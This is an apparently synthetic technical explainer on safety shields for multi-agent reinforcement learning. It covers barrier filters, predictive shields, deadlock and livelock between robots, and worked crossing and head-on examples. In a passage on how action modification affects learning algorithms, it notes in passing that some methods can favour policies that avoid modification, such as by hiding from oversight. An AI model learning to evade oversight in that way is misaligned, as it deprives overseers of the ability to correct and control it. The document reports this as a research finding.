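# Deadlock and Non-Collaborative Behaviour in Agents Behind Safety Shields

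## What a safety shield does and why it is linked to deadlock

A safety shield is software that sits between the part of a machine that chooses actions and the part that carries them out. It checks each proposed action and, if that action could lead to an unsafe state such as a collision, replaces it with a safe one. Engineers use shields on robots and drones because controllers trained by machine learning have no safety guarantee of their own. A known side effect of shields in groups of robots is that the robots sometimes stop before finishing the task.

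In the simplest case, two robots are on a straight line, each with its goal on the far side of the other. Each robot has a controller that outputs a velocity towards its goal and a shield that enforces a minimum distance between the robots. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) proves that two such robots always stop face to face, at the minimum distance and short of their goals, however far past each other the goals lie and however aggressive the controllers are. The controllers keep outputting a forward velocity and the shields keep cutting it to zero, even if there is open floor to either side. When the same researchers ran the method on three small wheeled robots, those also stalled and moved again only after manual intervention.

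### Policies, teams and objectives

The controller in that example is a one-line formula, but much of the work on shields concerns controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The nominal policy is the one whose actions a shield corrects, whether it was trained or written by hand. The shielded policy is the behaviour that results when those actions pass through the shield.

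In multi-agent reinforcement learning several agents learn at once in a shared environment. At each step every agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state that depends on all of those actions together, and each agent receives its reward. How well one agent does therefore depends on the policies of the others, as ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, point out. When the agents form a team, a single quantity can measure the performance of all of them. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, write it as a total cost,

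$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} l\big(x^k, \pi(x^k)\big),$$

where $x^k$ is the state of the whole team at time step $k$, $\pi(x^k)$ is the joint action that the agents' policies choose there, and $l$ is the cost of taking that action in that state. The aim is to make the sum as small as possible while no agent ever enters an unsafe state.

This sum is the objective. It runs over time, so a step that looks wasteful now can increase the sum later. It also covers the whole team, so the best plan may have one agent wait or take a detour to help another. In one of the paper's experiments, two drones have to keep a moving target in view, and they learn to divide the work so that each takes responsibility only while the target is on its own side.

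Zhang and colleagues use centralised training with distributed execution, a common way to train policies for multiple agents. During training, the learning algorithm has information about all the agents and adjusts their policies together. Afterwards, each agent acts on what it senses and on messages from its neighbours. (*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey by Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reserves "decentralised" for agents that do not communicate at all, but notes that the literature uses it interchangeably with "distributed".) No central program remains to settle conflicts, so any coordination must come from the trained policies or from those messages.

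### Three families of shield

Garg and colleagues describe a shield as a function that takes the current state and the proposed action and returns the action the machine will execute. Shields differ in how they determine whether an action is safe and in what they substitute when it is not.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought automaton shields, which forbid unsafe actions, to reinforcement learning. The designer writes the safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen, and supplies a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. An algorithm then treats this as a game between the agent and a hostile environment, and computes every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to one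 of those states. One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank with a valve that lets in up to 2 litres a second and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the valve could close again.

While the system runs, an automaton shield receives a description of the current state and the proposed action. It passes the action on if it is safe and substitutes a safe one if not. In Alshiekh and colleagues' 2017 construction, the shield picks the substitute arbitrarily from the safe actions, unless the policy supplies a ranking of the actions it would take next. They also describe a version that acts before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. With several agents, a single shield can check the joint action. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' shield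 changes as few agents' actions as possible. In their example, two agents are side by side in a row of cells, and one proposes to stay while the other proposes to move left into its cell. The shield changes (stay, left) to (stay, stay).

Barrier filters adjust actions, which suits machines whose actions are continuous quantities such as velocities. They rest on a control barrier function, $h$, which is zero or positive on a safe set of states and negative outside it. For two robots, $h$ can be the square of the distance between them minus the square of the minimum distance. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that every action must meet. In its simplest form it is

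$$\dot h(x,u) + \alpha\, h(x) \ge 0.$$

Here $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the system is in state $x$ and takes action $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer sets. The rate of change of $h$ plus $\alpha$ times $h$ must be at least zero. This means $h$ may fall quickly while it is large, must fall more slowly as it shrinks, and may not fall at all at zero, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. If noise or an error in the model pushes the system out, $h$ becomes negative and the condition forces it back up. A function $h$ qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state has an available action that meets the condition.

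Usually many actions meet it. The filter picks the one closest to the nominal policy's action $u_{\text{nom}}(x)$:

$$u^*(x) = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{nom}}(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) + \alpha\, h(x) \ge 0.$$

Given the state and a proposed action, the shield chooses the action closest to the proposal among those that satisfy the barrier condition. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the shield leaves it unchanged. For a large class of machines, the condition is linear in the action $u$, so finding the closest action is a quadratic program, a standard type of small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step.

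The correction is gentle at first. Suppose the minimum distance is 1 metre, $\alpha$ is 1 per second, and the two robots share the burden equally, as in the set-up of Grover and colleagues. At a distance of $D$ metres, the condition caps each robot's approach speed at $(D^2-1)/(4D)$ metres per second. At 3 metres the cap is about 0.67, so a robot whose nominal policy outputs 0.5 is unaffected. The cap falls to 0.375 at 2 metres, about 0.05 at 1.1 metres, and zero at 1 metre.

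Predictive shields look ahead, and many fall back on a backup policy, a simple policy such as braking that is known to be safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a backup policy by two properties. Once the machine is inside a small safe set, the policy keeps it there permanently, and from states around that set, the policy brings the machine into it within a fixed time without passing through any unsafe state. For a braking policy, the set might be all states in which the vehicle is stopped in a safe position. Braking helps only if there is enough distance to stop, so the backup policy works only from a limited range of states, which *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the recoverable states.

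The best-known method of this kind is model predictive shielding. At each update, the shield uses a model of the machine's motion to simulate, from the current state, one step under the nominal policy followed by the backup policy for its full duration. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the small safe set, the nominal policy controls the machine for that step. Otherwise the backup policy does. The shield never blends the two policies' actions. Kim and colleagues identify a reason this test can be too cautious. It checks whether braking would still work after the next step, not whether the nominal policy would have become unsafe, so the shield may override a policy that would have stayed safe by itself.

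The families overlap. Garg and colleagues also describe predictive shields that search for the smallest change to the proposed action over a whole planned path, and Kim and colleagues review a barrier filter that derives its safe set from a backup policy.

### Adding the shield after training or keeping it on throughout

Designers usually build a shield before training starts, but they can train the nominal policy without it and attach it at the end. A shield that corrects actions after the policy has chosen them works with a finished, fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues count this as the big advantage of such a shield. The drawback is that the policy learned in an environment where its actions always took effect.

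The alternative is to train the policy with the shield in place. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to compete against each other, the simulator executes the filtered action at every training step. The policy gets no description of the filter, but it learns from the results of the filtered actions. Even then, the shield generally has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of scoring an action that the shield has replaced. The designer can punish the unsafe proposal, which discourages such proposals but does not guarantee that the final policy will never make them. Or the designer can credit the proposal with the reward that the substitute earned, which gives the policy no reason to stop making it.

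### Deadlock, livelock and liveness

Deadlock means that agents stand still away from their goals although their nominal policies still command motion. Under Grover and colleagues' test, an agent is in deadlock when the shield outputs a zero action but the nominal action is nonzero. The earlier *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019) treats robots that control their acceleration, and it also requires zero velocity because a coasting robot has zero acceleration too. By this definition, a robot is not in deadlock if it has reached its goal or if its own policy makes it wait for a gap.

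"Deadlock" also has a second sense, which can mislead. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield "cannot deadlock", meaning that it always leaves the agent at least one permitted action. That action may be to stay put, so the proof does not rule out a robot staying put forever.

In livelock, the agents keep moving but make no lasting progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Grover and colleagues left it out of their 2022 analysis because they saw no oscillation in their simulations. However, *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies limit cycles, which are closed loops of motion that a system can repeat indefinitely, as well as the unwanted resting points that produce deadlock.

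Both are failures of liveness, the requirement that the task eventually gets done. Safety is the requirement that nothing bad happens, a notion that Ames and colleagues trace to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by noting that any breach of a safety property shows up within a finite stretch of behaviour. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is therefore a safety property, because after 30 minutes an observer can tell whether the drone has failed. "Eventually reach the target" is a liveness property, because however long the drone has hovered, it might still set off. A robot that never moves satisfies collision avoidance, at least while nothing runs into it. A barrier filter enforces safety as a hard constraint but accounts for progress towards the goal only by staying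 close to the nominal action.

Non-collaborative behaviour is broader than either. It covers agents that obstruct one another or neglect the team's goal even though a safe joint plan that serves the goal exists. The two drones watching a moving target would show it if their shields pushed them apart and left neither with the target in view. The team would be failing even though nothing had collided and neither drone had stopped.

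### The charge, and why people use shields anyway

Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that the policy after shielding "might not consider the same objective as the original ...", and that it "may result in noncollaborative behaviors or deadlocks". The suggested cause is a mismatch between what the policy learned to optimise and what the corrected actions achieve. Both claims are rightly hedged. They come from a review of related work, rely on three earlier papers, and help introduce a rival method that makes safety part of the training problem. The paper compares that method with learning methods that penalise or constrain unsafe behaviour and with model predictive control, a planning technique, so it does not test the claims about shields directly.

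The mismatch does not always worsen performance, and the effect seems to depend heavily on the shield's design. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to avoid a second drone that might try to hit it. With a shield on during training, it never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time that an unshielded drone needed. In another of their tests, with wind and buildings, a shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to take a long detour and lowered its final reward, while shields that allowed a small risk led to better results than no shield. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports a similar range of results for teams rather than single agents, with one over-cautious shield severely restricting movement and a better one preserving or even improving task performance.

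A shield provides a safety guarantee that does not depend on what the policy has learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) makes no assumptions about the learned policy, which can be a neural network that nobody understands. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also bases its safety proof on the backup controller and an analysis of uncertainty, so retraining the policy does not invalidate the proof. Garg and colleagues compared four broad approaches to safety in multi-robot learning and credited only shielding with guarantees in practice as well as in theory. Three of that survey's five authors also co-wrote the 2025 paper that criticises shields, so the critics do not appear to dismiss the approach.

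Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only relative to the model behind the shield, so the shield will not prevent a hazard that the model omits. They also explain that designers keep such models small enough to compute with by discarding every feature irrelevant to safety. For the delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest discarding the position of its destination, among other features. A shield built on that model cannot favour a safe action that leads towards the destination over one that leads away from it.

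## How correcting single actions changes the team's objective

A team's cost builds up over the whole task, whereas a barrier filter chooses one action at a time. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) set out both optimisation problems in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*. The team must find the policy with the lowest total cost among those that keep every state safe. At each step, the filter must find the action closest to the proposed one among those that meet the barrier condition.

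The filter solves for a single action, while the team's problem requires a policy that covers every state the team might reach. The task objective appears only in the team's problem, so the task influences the correction only through the action the nominal policy proposed. Zhang and colleagues remark that such a filter can be myopic, which may lead to liveness problems and deadlocks, but they cite earlier papers for this and do not test it.

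### Why the closest safe action can be a poor choice

Replacing an unsafe action with the closest safe one can lose more progress than necessary, because the distance between actions does not measure lost progress. Let $Q(x,u)$ be the total cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$ and then acting as well as safety allows from the next step on. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) prove that the best safe action is the one with the lowest $Q$. The safe action closest to the proposed one may have a higher $Q$. They do not investigate how much worse the closest action performs, but expect the difference to depend on the problem.

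In a variant of the head-on example, two robots are 2.41 metres apart, the minimum distance is 1 metre, $\alpha$ is 1 per second, and one filter corrects both robots together. The barrier condition then limits their combined approach speed to 1 metre per second. Both policies propose 1 metre per second, and the filter reduces each robot's speed to 0.5, whatever the robots are carrying. Suppose robot B carries an urgent load, so that slowing it by $s$ metres per second gives the team a penalty of $10s^2$, while slowing robot A by the same amount gives a penalty of $s^2$. The filter's choice has a total penalty of 2.75. The safe choice with the smallest penalty is about 0.09 metres per second for A and 0.91 for B, which has a total penalty of 0.91.

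The filter also does not look ahead. When two robots approach head-on, slowing down slightly is always a smaller change to the proposed velocity than turning aside, so a filter that minimises the change keeps slowing them until they stop. The problem it solves at each step has no term for ending up at a standstill. Grover and colleagues say that robots with such filters become trapped because of this lack of look-ahead.

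A further difficulty is that the nominal policy chose its action for what would follow if the machine carried it out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier control studies in which a policy with no information about the filter kept attempting unsafe actions. Each attempt triggered another override, and the machine oscillated.

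Training with the shield on does not always remove this mismatch. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. They prove that its solution is the best policy for an environment where nothing modifies the actions, even if something modified them throughout training. This is because Q-learning credits each reward to the action actually executed, but estimates future rewards as if the best action will always follow, even if the shield would replace it. With a strict shield, forbidden actions are also never executed during training, so their value estimates can be wrong. Gros and colleagues note that an unsafe action may therefore look like the best one.

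### Two robots at a crossing

The smallest team example is a crossing where robot A travels east, robot B travels north, and their paths share one cell. Each robot is one move from the shared cell and two moves from its goal. At every step, the team receives a penalty of 1 for each robot not yet at its goal. A robot may enter the shared cell in the same step that the other leaves it. Both policies output "go", which would be right for either robot alone.

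With no shield, both robots would enter the cell together and collide. If the collision did not stop them, they would reach their goals after two steps at a total cost of 4, and each policy chooses "go" because of this outcome. With shields, each robot's shield detects the conflict and replaces "go" with "stay", the same substitute that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use in their row of cells. Neither robot moves, so the state does not change. The policies and shields have no memory, so they produce the same outputs at every step and the robots stay where they are forever. The team incurs a cost of 2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, which multiplies a cost $k$ steps ahead by $0.9^k$, the total is $2/(1-0.9) = 20$.

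If only robot B waits, and only for one step, the team receives penalties of 2, 2 and 1 in successive steps. The total is 5, or $2 + 1.8 + 0.81 = 4.61$ with discounting. No safe plan has a lower total penalty, because one of the robots has to wait at least once.

The stall comes from correcting the robots separately. Telling both robots to "stay" changes two actions, whereas a single shield that changed as few actions as possible would hold back only one robot and reach the best total. Even that shield could hold back the wrong robot, because holding back either one counts as one changed action. If each step of delay carried a penalty of 5 for A and 1 for B, the total penalty would be 13 with B held back and 17 with A held back.

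Randomness can end the repetition. Suppose that each shield intervenes only when both robots propose "go", and that while both robots are waiting, each policy independently selects "go" or "stay" with equal probability. At each step, there is a 50% chance that exactly one robot proposes "go" and gets through. The team loses one step on average before this happens.

Memory can also resolve the deadlock if the robots use it differently. If B pauses for a step after a blocked attempt and A tries again at once, they lose one step and then cross. If both follow the same rule, they pause and retry at the same time, and block each other again.

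A rule of precedence, such as "A goes first", loses no steps at all.

| Behaviour at the crossing | Total cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both go and collide | 4 | 3.80 |
| A has precedence, B waits one step | 5 | 4.61 |
| Both toss a coin | 7 on average | 6.01 on average |
| One blocked attempt, then B pauses | 7 | 6.15 |
| Both stay for ever | no limit | 20 |

Randomness and memory in the policies help only because these shields respond to what the other robot actually proposes. A stricter shield permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an abstract example with the same structure as the crossing. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team's reward is highest for (1, 0). Strict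 separate shields allow only (0, 0) whatever the agents propose, at random or otherwise, since either agent's 1 would be unsafe if the other also chose 1. Their remedy is for agent 2's shield to commit to holding agent 2 to 0, so that agent 1's shield can safely permit 1. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a related failure, in which agents get stuck at the border between areas guarded by separate shields.

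B's commitment to stay out of the shared cell has to end, because otherwise A would reach its goal and B never would, at a discounted cost of 11.9. Adalat and colleagues write commitments in a temporal logic that includes "until", so a designer can require B to stay out only until A has had its turn.

### When a shield costs nothing

A shield has no effect on performance if the nominal policy never proposes an action that the shield would change. Oh and colleagues prove a more useful result for policies that do propose unsafe actions. Their result concerns a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and never changes a safe one. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in the safe set, the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure for ever. If a policy is optimal when trained behind a perfect filter, and the same filter stays on afterwards, the shielded policy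 performs as well as the best safe policy. If the policy is only nearly optimal behind the filter, its shielded performance is within the same margin of the best safe policy's. The proof also assumes that every training run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment's rules do not change over time.

A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and blocks every unsafe one, so the policy can produce any safe behaviour by proposing it, and no unsafe behaviour can get through. The best result behind the filter is therefore the best safe result. The filter's choice of substitute for an unsafe action does not affect this, since an optimal policy will propose a better action itself wherever the substitute is a bad one.

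This applies to the crossing, where the pair of shields that replaces (go, go) with (stay, stay) and leaves every other pair of actions unchanged is a perfect filter for the two robots taken together. The cost is 20 when each robot's policy is chosen as if it were alone, but a team optimising a joint policy behind the shields would learn to propose (go, stay), which lowers the cost to 4.61.

Langlois and Everitt's result on Q-learning does not contradict this, because the learners in the two papers attribute outcomes to different actions. Oh and colleagues' learner attributes each outcome to the action it proposed, so it learns the filter's effect as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt's learner attributes the outcome to the action the machine executed, so it learns nothing about the filter replacing its proposed action.

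These conditions are hard to meet. A barrier filter is usually not perfect in this sense, because it limits the speed of two approaching robots well before they reach the minimum distance, even if they can stop at once and could safely go faster. A shield that relies on braking rejects actions after which braking would fail, even if swerving would have worked. Oh and colleagues tested their claim on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, and saw no safety violations during training and final performance at least as good as that of unfiltered policies. The theorem applies to a single learner and extends to a team only if one filter and one optimisation cover the joint action.

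Separate shields also require that every combination of actions from the agents' permitted lists be safe. At the crossing, lists that permitted every safe pair would also permit an unsafe one. Adalat and colleagues prove that the team can still reach the best safe result if at least one set of commitments in the designer's library permits the optimal joint policy. They do not guarantee that their learning procedure will settle on such a set.

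### Whether the objective really changes

The epigraph-form paper by Zhang and colleagues says that a shielded policy might not consider the original objective. Taken literally, the idea that a shield alters the objective is wrong. Langlois and Everitt's formal model keeps the reward function exactly as it was and adds one component, a rule that gives the probability of each executed action for a given policy and state. A sequence of executed actions earns the same reward with or without the rule. The rule changes which sequence a given policy produces. At the crossing, the policies that always propose "go" lead to a discounted cost of 3.8 without shields and 20 with them, under the same cost function. (A penalty for unsafe actions, by contrast, does rewrite the reward function.)

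The claim that correcting single actions changes the team's objective makes more sense if "objective" means the function that the resulting behaviour optimises. Such a function always exists in a trivial sense, because any behaviour is optimal under a function that penalises every departure from it. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) sets a stricter test, requiring the function to accumulate over unlimited time and to reward both safety and closeness to the nominal action. The standard barrier filter fails this test because its action is optimal at each instant but the resulting motion is not optimal over time.

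Krstic then shows that doubling the filter's correction is enough to pass the test. In his simplest example, a machine moves along a line at velocity $u$, and its position $x$ must stay below zero. At $x = -1$, with a nominal velocity of 3 towards the boundary, the standard filter reduces the velocity to 1. The doubled correction takes it to $-1$, so the machine backs away. The doubled filter minimises the machine's final position plus a cost that builds up over time. While the nominal velocity $u_0$ is too fast for the barrier condition, that cost grows at the rate

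$$c = x + \frac{(u-u_0)^2}{4\,(u_0+x)}.$$

The term $x$ penalises being near the boundary, and the fraction penalises departures from the nominal velocity. When the nominal velocity needs no correction, the penalty for any departure is infinite. The cost does not measure progress on the task. So even a filter that optimises over time is optimising a mixture of distance from the boundary and closeness to the nominal policy, and the team's cost affects the result only to the extent that the nominal policy's proposals still reflect it.

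When something modifies a policy's actions during training, the objective the policy is optimised for depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning optimises for the unmodified environment. Langlois and Everitt show that methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, optimise for the environment with the modification in place. These methods can also favour policies that avoid the modification, for example by hiding from oversight. One adaptation of a third algorithm, Sarsa, leads to equations that sometimes have no solution, and the algorithm then has no policy to converge to.

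### Whether a longer look-ahead helps

Predictive shields simulate several steps, but in the standard formulation that Garg and colleagues give, this does not close the gap between the two problems. The future appears only in the constraints, which require the planned path to stay safe and to end in a set of states where the machine can remain safe. The filter still minimises the distance between the proposed action and the first action of the plan. A longer horizon may allow more actions to pass the safety test, but it does not change how the filter chooses among them.

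Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, proposed a filter that simulates the nominal controller over the next $M$ steps and minimises a weighted sum of the corrections over all of them. They wanted to reduce chattering, in which a controller keeps driving a machine towards a boundary and the filter keeps pushing it back. In one test, a small drone was commanded to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres. They flew five trials with each setting.

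Raising the horizon $M$ from 1 to 10 cut the drone's average oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. A measure of how sharply the commands changed fell from 30.3 at $M=1$ to 23.2 at $M=2$, 13.7 at $M=5$ and 6.2 at $M=10$. The overall size of the corrections fell by about a third, but the filter intervened in 194 of 497 time steps instead of 76 because it began correcting earlier. In a separate simulation, the longer horizon increased computing time by about 60 per cent. The smoother motion and smaller corrections do not show that the drone performed its task better, because the filter was still tracking the nominal controller's commands rather than minimising a task cost.

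*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the task itself into the correction. When the proposed action fails the safety test, a planner searches for a safe sequence of $n$ actions that maximises the reward over those steps plus the learned policy's estimate of the reward after them. The machine executes the first action and repeats the process. The paper defines recovery regret as the average long-run reward lost by using the substitute action instead of the best one. With unlimited search and some mild assumptions, this regret is at most of order $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. (The detailed proof arrives at $n\gamma^n$, which also shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows.)

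In simulation, the planning shield did much better than a plain braking-type shield on some tasks and no better on others. On the hardest task, an agent had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. An agent that controlled its acceleration directly had an average return of 13.0 on this task with the planner and −0.9 without it. With a single rotating wall, the same type of agent scored 11.6 with or without the planner. Across the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the planning shield intervened about 21 times per episode on average, and the plain shield about 90 times.

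The paper also varied the planning horizon on the two-wall task. Planning one step ahead did much worse than planning five, on both reward and number of interventions. Planning nine steps ahead led to faster learning than planning five, but final performance was the same. A plausible reason is that simulating the extra steps helps less once the learned estimate of later reward is accurate. Early in training, one agent got stuck between the walls for a long time because this estimate was poor. The search effort grows roughly exponentially with the horizon, and at five steps each planned correction took 0.4 seconds in unoptimised code. The method also requires a deterministic environment and an exact model of it.

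In all these experiments, the shield controlled a single machine. For teams, look-ahead has a limit that neither a longer horizon nor a better objective can remove. At the crossing, "stay" is the only safe action available to a strict shield that must allow for anything the other robot might do.

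## Why robots behind a barrier filter come to a standstill

When two robots with barrier filters meet head-on, they stop at the minimum distance because each filter's correction there cancels the velocity the policy proposed. Grover and colleagues derive the size of this correction from the optimisation problem the filter solves, and the same derivation gives the positions where robots can get stuck.

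They consider robots that control their velocity directly. Robot $i$ is at position $p_i$, and its nominal policy proposes a velocity towards its goal $g_i$, proportional to the distance left: $u_i^{\text{nom}} = k_i(g_i - p_i)$. For every other robot $j$, the barrier function is again $h_{ij} = \|p_i-p_j\|^2 - d_{\min}^2$, where $d_{\min}$ is the minimum distance. The rate at which $h_{ij}$ changes depends on both robots' velocities, so each robot takes half of the burden and solves

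$$\min_{u_i}\ \|u_i-u_i^{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad -(p_i-p_j)\cdot u_i \le \tfrac{\alpha}{4}\,h_{ij}\ \text{ for every other robot } j.$$

The left side of the constraint is robot $i$'s speed towards robot $j$ multiplied by the distance between them. The constraint therefore limits how fast robot $i$ may approach robot $j$ and does not restrict sideways motion.

### Deadlock as a balance of pushes

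In a deadlock, the filter outputs zero although the nominal control is not zero. The nominal control must break at least one constraint, because otherwise the filter would pass it on unchanged.

The solution of a constrained optimisation problem like this one has to satisfy a standard set of equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. They assign each constraint a number $\mu_{ij}$, called a multiplier, which is never negative. The multiplier is zero unless the constraint is active, meaning that robot $i$ is approaching robot $j$ as fast as the filter allows. The velocity that the filter outputs is then

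$$u_i = u_i^{\text{nom}} + \tfrac12\sum_{j}\mu_{ij}\,(p_i-p_j).$$

The vector $p_i-p_j$ points from robot $j$ to robot $i$, so each active constraint adds a push directly away from one neighbour. In a deadlock $u_i$ is zero, which gives

$$k_i(g_i-p_i) + \tfrac12\sum_{j}\mu_{ij}\,(p_i-p_j) = 0.$$

The first term pulls the robot towards its goal, and the pushes from its neighbours cancel that pull exactly. Grover and colleagues compare this to a balance of forces, with the multipliers as the stiffness of springs between the robots. The terms are velocities in a calculation rather than forces, and the robots need not touch.

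Deadlock can occur only on the boundary of the safe set, where $h$ is zero for at least one pair of robots. Suppose a robot has stopped while all its neighbours are farther away than the minimum distance. Its speed towards each of them is zero, and the filter would allow a positive speed, so no constraint is active. The filter therefore outputs the nominal velocity, which is not zero, and this contradicts the assumption that the robot has stopped.

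The same holds for robots that control their acceleration, although their barrier function is different. In the 2019 paper by Grover and colleagues, $h$ is the highest closing speed from which two robots could still brake to a halt at the minimum distance, minus their actual closing speed. When both robots are at rest, $h$ is zero only if they are exactly the minimum distance apart.

### The head-on meeting in numbers

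In the earlier head-on example, with a minimum distance of 1 metre and $\alpha$ equal to 1 per second, the filter caps each robot's approach speed at $(d^2-1)/(4d)$ metres per second when the robots are $d$ metres apart. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each policy proposes a constant 1 metre per second towards a goal far beyond the other robot.

| Distance (m) | Push from the filter (m/s) | Executed speed of each robot (m/s) | Time since the filter first acted (s) |
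|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 4.24 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.73 |
| 1.2 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 3.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | never quite reached |

The filter has no effect beyond 4.24 metres. Closer in, its push grows until it equals the nominal velocity. From the moment the filter acts, $h$ decays exponentially, and the distance follows $d^2 = 1 + 16.9\,e^{-t}$. The robots never completely stop, but after seven seconds they are within a centimetre of the minimum distance and moving at less than half a centimetre per second. A deadlock detector therefore has to compare speeds with a small threshold rather than zero.

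These equations also explain why a more aggressive controller does not help. Suppose robot A's policy proposes 1 metre per second and robot B's proposes 0.25. A's filter begins to act when the robots are 4.24 metres apart, and B's only at 1.62 metres. From then on, both constraints are active, and each robot's speed depends only on the distance between the robots. A's higher nominal speed only makes the filter's correction to A's speed larger. Grover and colleagues prove their general result for two robots by following the phases in which neither constraint is active, then one, then both.

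### What a small sideways component does

In the proof, the robots and their goals are all on one line. Each nominal velocity and each push points along this line, so neither robot ever gets a velocity that would take it around the other.

A small sideways component changes the outcome, because the constraint does not limit sideways motion. Suppose the two robots have already stalled at 1 metre, and each policy now adds a velocity of $\varepsilon$ metres per second to its own left. The filters still cancel the forward part, but the sideways part passes through and the robots begin to circle each other at a constant distance. If $\varphi$ is the angle through which the line between them has turned, then

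$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = 2\sin\varphi + 2\varepsilon\cos\varphi.$$

The second term starts the turn, and the first then speeds it up. Once the line has turned, part of each robot's forward velocity points past the other robot, and the filter lets that part through. When the robots are side by side, they can drive on to their goals. This takes about 1.5 seconds if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, 2.7 seconds if it is 0.01, and 3.8 seconds if it is 0.001. Making the sideways component a hundred times smaller adds a little over two seconds.

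The robots can pass each other only if their sideways velocity components differ. If both components point north with equal size, the robots slide north together and stay face to face. They remain in this livelock, moving without passing, for as long as the policies keep proposing those velocities.

### Where the deadlock states are and how many there are

When there are only two robots, each pushes the other along the line between them. To cancel this push, the pull towards the goal must lie on the same line. So in every two-robot deadlock, the robots are exactly the minimum distance apart, and each robot's goal is on the line through them, in the direction of the other robot. For given goals, these states form a single line segment in the four-dimensional space of the robots' positions.

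Grover and colleagues prove that the set of two-robot deadlock states has measure zero, so robots placed at random would have zero probability of starting in deadlock. Deadlock can still be common in operation, because robots that start elsewhere may move into such a state and stay there. Every pair that starts on the line through the goals, facing the wrong way round, ends up in deadlock.

Three robots can deadlock in two kinds of arrangement. In a triangle, every pair is at the minimum distance and each robot gets two pushes. In a chain, the middle robot is at the minimum distance from both others, while the two end robots are farther apart and get one push each. Any of the three robots can be in the middle, so there are four arrangements in all.

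To count arrangements for larger teams, Grover and colleagues draw a graph with a dot for each robot and a line between any two robots at the minimum distance. There are $N(N-1)/2$ possible lines among $N$ robots, and each is either present or absent, so there are at most $2^{N(N-1)/2}$ graphs. For a lower bound, they count only closed rings and open chains. These can always exist in the plane, and there are

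$$\tfrac12 (N-1)! + \tfrac12 N! = \tfrac12 (N+1)(N-1)!$$

of them for three or more robots. This comes to 4 for three robots, 15 for four, 72 for five and almost two million for ten.

Grover and colleagues counted 18 arrangements for four robots in their simulations. That equals the number of graphs in which each robot is linked to one or two others: 12 chains, 3 rings and 3 ways to split into separate pairs. A robot can also have three neighbours at the minimum distance, so the full number is higher. These counts don't measure how often deadlock happens, because each arrangement also needs goals in suitable places. They show why a method that handles each arrangement separately soon becomes impractical, and Grover and colleagues limit their escape procedure to two and three robots.

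### One robot and one obstacle

A single robot can also deadlock if a fixed obstacle stands between it and its goal, because the filter's push can cancel the nominal velocity in the same way. In control theory, a state in which a system stays put is an equilibrium. The robot is meant to reach the equilibrium at its goal, but it can halt at an unwanted one behind the obstacle.

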